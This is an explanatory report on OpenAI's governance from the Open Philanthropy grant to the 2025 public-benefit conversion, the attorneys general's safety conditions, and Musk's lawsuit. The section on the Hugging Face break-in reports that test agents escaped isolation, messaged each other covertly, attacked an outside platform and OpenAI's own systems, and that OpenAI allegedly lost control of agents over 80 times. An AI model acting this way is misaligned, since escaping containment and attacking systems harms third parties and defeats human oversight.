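After the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, who had run or advised large organizations such as the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on OpenAI's mission. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.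 The nonprofit still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

### Was the grant a mistake?

The seat cost Open Philanthropy relatively little money. It paid 3 percent of what Microsoft invested in 2019 and received a board vote, which Microsoft did not have. Some supporters credit the seat with making OpenAI take alignment research more seriously. They cite OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to such research over four years. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024. The promise is therefore poor evidence of his influence, though he may have had considerable influence in private.

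In 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the seat's low price was a bad sign. The grant was 3 percent of the $1 billion OpenAI expected, which he thought was too little to matter much to it. He concluded that OpenAI must have given the seat in exchange for Open Philanthropy lending its reputation to OpenAI by endorsing it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

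Hoffman was too quick to dismiss the money, since most of the $1 billion never arrived. Open Philanthropy's payments would have been especially useful after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts in the autumn of 2017. But Hoffman was probably right about the endorsement. The grant made OpenAI look like a respectable employer for people who worried about AI, and some critics believe that these people's work sped up OpenAI's progress far more than the $30 million did. These employees also did much of OpenAI's safety research, so it is hard to say whether the endorsement did more harm than good.

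Other critics accept the original grant and think the mistake was failing to keep the seat. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy could have asked for a lasting right to name a director, ideally written into the bylaws, and then used it to appoint someone after Toner left. This is a sensible criticism, but such a right would not have saved the board in November 2023, when the directors lost because the staff were ready to leave. It would also have been awkward to use once Karnofsky's wife was running a competitor. The board's failure to fill its three vacancies is harder to judge. A full board might have been better prepared for the crisis, but it might never have voted to dismiss Altman.

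Defenders and critics of the grant also disagree about what would have happened without it. Defenders are confident that OpenAI would have existed anyway. They think it would have run out of money sooner and turned to investors before 2019, in which case the grant may have delayed its commercial phase. Critics reply that AI research is unpredictable and that the $30 million paid for additional attempts at a breakthrough. With fewer results to show, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from investors, or might not have attracted Microsoft. The dispute can't be fully settled, but Open Philanthropy could have settled part of it by publishing its planned 2020 review of whether its involvement was making a tangible difference.

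## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised a fifth of its computing power over four years for the team's alignment research. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company published in 2026, lists Superalignment as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI closed in about two years.

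Nobody could enforce the promise. OpenAI had made it in a public announcement, not in a contract with a funder, and does not appear to have published figures showing how much computing power the team received. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be 2 percent of the total. An attorney general could perhaps have argued that dropping the promise betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, but the directors could have answered that they had found better ways to pursue safety.

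The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the commitments OpenAI made in October 2025. They obtained these commitments before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI (2024) announced its conversion plan on December 27, 2024. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI argued that investors would provide that much money only in return for ordinary shares. It also objected that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a restriction that had been the mission's main protection since 2019.

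Under the plan, the for-profit business would become a PBC and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares, at a value supported by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have been one of the richest charities in history, but it would have had no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder.

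### The opposition and the reversal

Former staff objected almost immediately. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit focused on other causes would leave the business free to become a "normal company". He thought the original mission should guide the business's decisions on prices and safety measures. Leike also criticized the plan.

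A group of former employees later took the matter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in an open letter. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* explains that the existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, whereas the directors of a PBC would have to balance the two. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the change would strengthen the nonprofit, and that Anthropic was also a PBC but did not support a nonprofit. But Anthropic had not begun as a charity, so it had no charitable assets to protect.

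About 60 nonprofits and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that they wanted him to go to court and have OpenAI's charitable assets accounted for before any restructuring continued. Their petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, also asked him to move those assets to independent nonprofits. This remedy would have suited a hospital or an insurer better than an AI laboratory, because it would have secured the money for charity without by itself giving anyone with a duty to the public control over how OpenAI built AI.

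On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) reversed its position and said that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also become a large shareholder. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI kept its plan to abolish the profit caps. Altman wrote that caps had made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

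OpenAI did not concede that its first plan had been unlawful. In a letter to Bonta dated ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with the law and that many of the petition's arguments failed when the facts were fairly stated. The attorneys general probably influenced the reversal more than the public campaign did. They could have sued to block the restructuring, and few investors would have wanted to put billions into a company while two states were challenging its legal form. The campaigners gave the two offices legal arguments and a reason to act quickly.

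### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign that had opposed the original plan, compares the old structure, the December plan and the outcome. The main differences are:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
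|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it | The PBC's own board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above the caps, and reportedly about 2% of the equity | Shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares and a warrant |
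| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion at the time, based on OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Microsoft held about 27 percent, or $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI says its early donors gave $137 million in cash, so the Foundation's stake was worth about 950 times their gifts.

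The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year and would make the existing shares worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many extra shares the Foundation would receive.

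Critics say that the nonprofit gave up something more valuable. Under the old terms, it would have received everything above the investors' caps, which totalled more than $250 billion. Suppose the caps came to exactly $250 billion, and ignore the warrant, the nonprofit's small earlier holding and any later dilution:

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
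|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI earns less than about $338 billion for its owners, and much worse if it earns trillions, the case the caps were meant for. Investors already valued the company at $500 billion. If $250 billion of that went to capped returns, the nonprofit would get the other $250 billion, nearly twice what it received.

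This subtraction is too simple, because the true total of the caps was higher and the limit on Microsoft's largest investment was rising by 20 percent a year. OpenAI could also argue that nobody would have valued it at $500 billion if the caps had stayed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) emphasizes that the nonprofit now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps. That is an advantage for a charity that wants to pay for safety work while that work can still make a difference.

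OpenAI says that independent advisers supported the terms and that its board approved them unanimously. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of her three main concerns. She hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but the announcement gives no valuation. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's own assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain doubted that it was, but noted that no one could fully assess it without details of the warrant and the old caps. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal in light of evidence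 from Musk's trial.

The Foundation has been slow to spend its new wealth. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without a timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By September its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so this was about half of 1 percent. The law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, which would have been $10 billion. (The Foundation's grants include some for AI safety.)

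### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI agreed to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Jennings announced largely matching conditions the next day. The most important are:

- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, during both the development and the release of models. It can require precautions and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
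- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests at all, although the directors of a PBC normally must.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights, or moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal, at the Foundation's expense.
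- Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see its papers. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only the Foundation.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. An ordinary PBC can keep such reports private.

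None of OpenAI's donors had obtained anything like this. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court will hear any dispute. The two states also made their agreement conditional on OpenAI keeping its promises, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out, and reserved the right to go to court.

Neither state defined "safety and security" in the terms. The phrase plainly covers the decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it is unclear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty did not expressly extend to lobbying. The committee's powers rest on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published. The attorneys general have a right to notice of a proposed change but cannot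 veto it. One who objected would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or ask a court to stop it.

Delaware required the company to use the principles of the OpenAI Charter, so the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI survived the restructuring. But *Not For Private Gain* argues that this promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

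The committee has used its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. The testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), gives no reasons for the delays and does not show whether they cost OpenAI money, so it is hard to know how the company would react if the committee refused to approve a release and the refusal was expensive.

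### The special voting share

The Foundation's 26 percent stake consists of ordinary shares, which it can sell to pay for grants. It also holds Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company, and most issues of new shares that carry votes for directors.

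Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. New funding rounds do not dilute this power either. If control had depended on the 26 percent stake, every large grant would have reduced the Foundation's influence over OpenAI.

Class N control has two weak points. The Foundation's board may give up the stock, and shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Assuming one vote per ordinary share and the October 2025 holdings, a removal the Foundation opposed would need nine-tenths of the remaining votes, so Microsoft could block it alone. If the Foundation had sold its ordinary shares to investors other than Microsoft, the other shareholders would together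 hold 73 percent of the votes and could remove a director without Microsoft's support. The Foundation would choose the replacement, but its appointees would know they might be removed for being cautious.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays that Kolter later described are some evidence against this view. But the nonprofit tried to use its authority most forcefully in 2023, when its directors dismissed Altman, and Class N stock would not have helped then because they already had the legal right to dismiss him.

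### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's control of the company means little if the same people run both. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since the directors in 2023 had complained that they were not kept informed, and people who attend the company's meetings should know more about its plans. But the shared directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and when the Foundation's board decides whether to replace the company's directors, its members are mostly judging themselves. California's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, provided by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

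In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer of OpenAI to appear on its website. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the requirement is easy to meet if outside business ties do not disqualify a director.

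Some of those ties are substantial. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company it had once considered merging with. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. These interests make it harder to rely on the directors' own judgment of their independence, though they do not prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI.

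Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the Foundation's deadline to have a second director who served only the Foundation. He had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He had also advised Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. The Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer at the company. He kept a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation but agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI there.

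Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware, which asked for two directors outside the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he also meets California's condition, although the memorandum's phrase "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) could be read as requiring OpenAI to move someone who was already on the board in 2025. It calls the timing a public relations move, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism over safety that summer. The appointment gave the committee a member who understands the technical problems and has worked at the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four of them to win a vote.

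### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest test of the new arrangements so far came in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the models as agents to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. Others broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

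Staff had missed several chances to stop this. Not For Private Gain recounts that a team noticed agents communicating as early as May but did not understand what it meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack about a week after it happened, once Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

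It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had reviewed the test. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have required stricter isolation or monitoring. But its power to halt a release did not help, because the models did the damage before their release. The committee consists of part-time directors who depend on staff for information, and the staff had misjudged the danger.

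Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, and by September the Foundation still had no chief executive. The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. The Foundation therefore had the right to demand more help, but it is unclear whether it did, so the company may not be to blame for the lack of staff. When a lawyer at Musk's trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company did the research and "ensures safety". The Foundation still has to check the company's work, even if it is reasonable to leave the research to the company.

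In September, the campaign also assessed 20 of the conditions individually. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the supply of resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The remaining four were uncertain, only partly met or not yet due. The company had not yet published its first annual report.

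A breach of the mission-only duty would be hard to prove. California or Delaware would have to show that directors took shareholders' interests into account, for example when OpenAI resumed testing on July 7. The directors may not have known of that decision, and careless supervision would not necessarily mean that anyone had put profit first. If they did know, they could give a safety reason, that OpenAI needed to learn what its models could do before releasing them.

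### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

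The suit does not appear to rely on the memorandum. The complaint's title page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the California Attorney General's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions the 2025 conditions. Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI company that had never been a charity.

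These laws are a practical choice because they do not require the state to prove what the directors were thinking, and they let it seek civil penalties and an order to remove the danger. Bonta may also prefer to keep the memorandum in reserve, since it expressly preserves his other rights. But the state's first major lawsuit over safety at OpenAI since the restructuring seems not to use the safety terms the state negotiated a year earlier. Suing the Foundation is also awkward, because the office responsible for protecting its charitable assets is now seeking penalties from it.

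The dispute over information bears more directly on the memorandum. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to give his office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. If his account is right, he did not learn what he needed to know about the incidents from those meetings. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

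### The planned listing

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Bracy and Aguilar said could reach $1 trillion. According to reports in September, the listing was expected in 2027 or sooner. At $1 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion before any dilution. After listing, the Foundation could also sell its shares much more easily and put the money into grants.

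A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its Class N stock would remain in place. Changing that stock's rights would require the Foundation's approval and notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive a listing. EyesOnOpenAI, to which Bracy and Aguilar belong, has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI tell investors how a controlling charity could affect the value of their shares. The coalition wants stronger charitable control, but its warning could deter investors and increase the pressure on OpenAI to weaken that control.

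Public shareholders could also sue more easily over how the directors balance competing interests, since they would need only $2 million worth of shares rather than 2 percent of the company. If the safety committee held back a profitable model, shareholders might claim that the directors had neglected their interests, and the directors would reply that they were forbidden to consider those interests on safety issues. A court might then have to decide what counts as a safety issue, which the attorneys general left undefined.

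## Musk's lawsuit over his gifts to OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to do as a donor what the attorneys general did for the public. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court in Oakland on August 5. Microsoft later became a defendant. Musk said he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and be open source. If he was right, the gifts had created a charitable trust, and OpenAI was legally bound by both terms.

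Neither term was about safety, since a nonprofit that published all its work could still build something dangerous. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, did mention safety in his opening statement, where he described OpenAI's mission as the "safe, open development of artificial intelligence", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But when Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial.

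### Musk's argument and OpenAI's answers

A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is an outright gift for the charity's general purposes. Musk therefore had to show that he had attached terms to his money. He had no gift agreement, so he relied on his own testimony, OpenAI's founding documents, and emails in which the founders agreed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". He also cited assurances Altman and Brockman gave him in late 2017, and Brockman's private note that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

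OpenAI had four main answers:

- Nobody had written down any restriction. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the gifts came with no strings attached, as The Decoder (2026) reports.
- Musk had himself supported a for-profit company in 2017, on condition that he controlled it. This makes it harder to believe that he had given his money on the understanding that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit. It does not rule it out, since a donor may offer to give up a term at a price and then not get the price.
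- The money had reached OpenAI through a fiscal sponsor and donor-advised funds, so it was no longer Musk's when OpenAI received it.
- He had sued too late.

The dates of the gifts also weakened Musk's case. He had given most of the money before the assurances of late 2017, so for those gifts he had to rely on terms from 2015 or 2016. He gave just under $10 million, about a quarter of the total, after he left the board in February 2018, which paid for office space.

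### The March 2025 order

In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. He argued that OpenAI lacked approval from the California and Delaware attorneys general and might never get it, as OpenAI (2026) recounts in a court filing. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in March 2025.

A plaintiff seeking such an order must normally show that he is likely to win, and the judge considered it a toss-up whether a trust existed. The founders had made many statements about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, but no signed agreement made them terms of Musk's gifts. If there was a trust, she thought fairness would favour keeping OpenAI's legal form as it was, because Altman and Brockman had said they did not intend to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also accepted, in a footnote, that Musk had standing (the right to bring the claim).

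### Why the case went to trial

OpenAI then asked her to decide the case without a trial. She declined on January 15, 2026, and her ruling (reproduced on FindLaw) explained at greater length why a donor could sue.

American courts often follow the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by legal scholars, judges and practitioners. The second edition, from 1959, said that neither the donor who created a charitable trust nor the donor's heirs could sue to enforce it. The third edition, in a volume from 2012, lists the donor among those who can. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California's courts treat the third edition as an update of the second and do not adopt it phrase by phrase.

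Her closest precedent was the 2005 case over the surgery chair at UCLA. OpenAI pointed out that the donor in that case had written into the gift what would happen if UCLA broke its terms. She replied that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, and that Musk's right to advise his funds was a similar interest. The comparison seems strained, because Musk could advise a fund only on money that it had not yet paid out.

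OpenAI's argument about intermediaries started from the rule that a federal court will hear only a plaintiff who has suffered an injury of his own. Musk had given up ownership of the money when he paid it to Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab*, a 2022 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, turned away a donor who complained about the fees on his donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons why that case was different:

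- Pinkert had sued the sponsor of his fund over a side issue. Musk was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms.
- Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Musk had a right to recommend grants and had used it to send money to OpenAI.
- Pinkert had not attached any restriction to a gift. Musk said that he had.

She added that a ruling for OpenAI would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. This is a good practical point, because a sponsor that handles gifts for many donors has little reason to sue a charity over one of them. But she did not really resolve the difficulty that Musk's agreements with the funds described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable. Any terms must therefore have applied to the funds' payments to OpenAI, and the funds were the legal donors of those payments.

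Gonzalez Rogers left the trial to determine whether Musk had attached the two terms, but she rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research. On this view, a donor to an AI safety group could perhaps enforce a purpose the group already had, if the donor gave for that purpose and not simply to the group.

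The claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties also survived. The evidence included notes from an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI.

### The trial

According to AI Law Wiki, Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, 2026, two days before jury selection. That left two claims against OpenAI and its founders: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at his expense). The judge had put his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims into a second phase.

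Musk testified first, from April 28 to 30. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, testified next and was asked whether the donations carried restrictions. The jury also heard from Altman, Brockman and Zilis, and saw recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Molo used the recorded testimony to question Altman's honesty. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him that the company's investments violated any commitment.

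Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said that Musk had sued because he "didn't get his way". MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) shows that on April 30 the two sides were still arguing over Musk's right to sue. Musk now also argued that a statute entitled him to sue because OpenAI had solicited his gifts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive document or contract after two weeks of testimony, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors believed.

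Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their leadership roles and the for-profit company dismantled, Tom's Hardware reports. He also wanted a payment, reported at between $130 billion and $150 billion, which he had asked the court in April to direct to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. The nonprofit owned roughly a quarter of the company, so it would in effect have borne about a quarter of any payment it received from the company.

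A judge normally decides claims of this kind, so the nine jurors served only as advisers. They began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and finished at 10:23. While they deliberated, Judge Gonzalez Rogers started a hearing on remedies. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that there was a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and other outlets reported that the judge adopted this finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

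### When the clock started

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period began when he discovered the wrong, or should have discovered it. Counting back from August 5, 2024, the question was what he knew, or ought to have known, by these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk tells the others to leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit; he later testifies that he began to suspect a swindle that year |
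| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary; Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sends a draft of the public announcement; Musk asks him to say that Musk has no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
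| **August 5, 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **August 5, 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |

Musk testified that he had realized what was happening in three phases, the last of which began around 2022. The Ringer (2026) calls this timing convenient. His lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment, which they said removed the limits on profit. (In fact the deal kept a limit on Microsoft's return, though a rising one.)

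Musk had a reasonable argument on the nonprofit term. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the new subsidiary. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the profit cap or the nonprofit's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property. A donor who sued then might have been told that OpenAI was still a charity and that nothing had gone wrong yet.

If Musk gave on the condition that OpenAI be open source, he publicly said that OpenAI was breaking that condition almost a year before the earlier cut-off. In September 2020, after reports that OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear which event they thought should have alerted him.

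### What the court did not decide

Savitt told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". They had not gone that far. They answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict does not establish whether:

- Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, with or without the two terms
- OpenAI, Altman or Brockman broke such a trust or enriched themselves unjustly
- Microsoft knowingly helped them
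- Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business gave him "unclean hands", a defence against plaintiffs who have themselves behaved badly in the matter, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists among the points the jury never reached
- anyone owed the nonprofit money

The January ruling on donors' standing is also not settled law. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them, and California's state courts have the final say on California trust law.

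On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because creating "a precedent to loot charities" would be destructive to charitable giving (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The verdict did not create that precedent, because it did not approve anything OpenAI had done. By May 26, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

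The appeal would be difficult because when Musk discovered the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's answer that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won the appeal, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back to the Oakland court to decide whether there had ever been a trust.

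### What a donor could do differently

Musk could have avoided much of this with a short written agreement in 2016, like the UCLA donor's. Writing one would also have forced him to define terms such as "open source", which might have meant publishing research papers, releasing the models, or only refusing exclusive licences. The parties could hardly have argued about a breach without settling which meaning applied.

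A donor who gives through a fund needs the same terms in the grant agreement between the fund and the charity. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue without them, but another judge might not. The donor should also explicitly reserve the right to enforce the terms.

The time limit for suing is harder to plan for, because an organization can move away from its purpose in small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit. A donor could require written notice before the charity transfers major assets, creates a for-profit subsidiary or grants an exclusive licence. The time limit would then run from a known date, and the donor would hear of the change while it was still possible to object. The two sides could also agree in writing to suspend the time limit while they negotiated. Musk received something close to notice in August 2018, when Altman sent him the term sheet, but he did not act on it.

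### The case against donor control

The older rule barred donors from suing, for sensible reasons. A completed gift belongs to the charity, which must use it for the public, and the attorney general represents the public. In 1964 California's supreme court allowed some others to sue, but it still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", mainly by members of the general public. A donor can have worse motives than a stranger, though, and by 2024 Musk owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Savitt accused him of holding back his claims to use them as a weapon against a company he could not beat in the market.

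Other donors had given OpenAI roughly 70 percent of its early money, and some of them may have preferred a well-funded company to a small, open charity. If each donor could enforce private understandings from old emails, the board might have faced contradictory terms. Permanent terms can also become harmful. A duty to publish every model might have seemed safe in 2015, but by 2026 it could have obliged OpenAI to release software that could break into other companies' computers.

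California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Six months later, acting without Musk, the attorneys general of both states obtained enforceable conditions that, unlike his two terms, deal with safety. But the lawsuit forced OpenAI to produce emails, private notes and sworn testimony that the public would otherwise not have seen, and a coalition of nonprofits has since used evidence from the trial to ask California to reopen its settlement.

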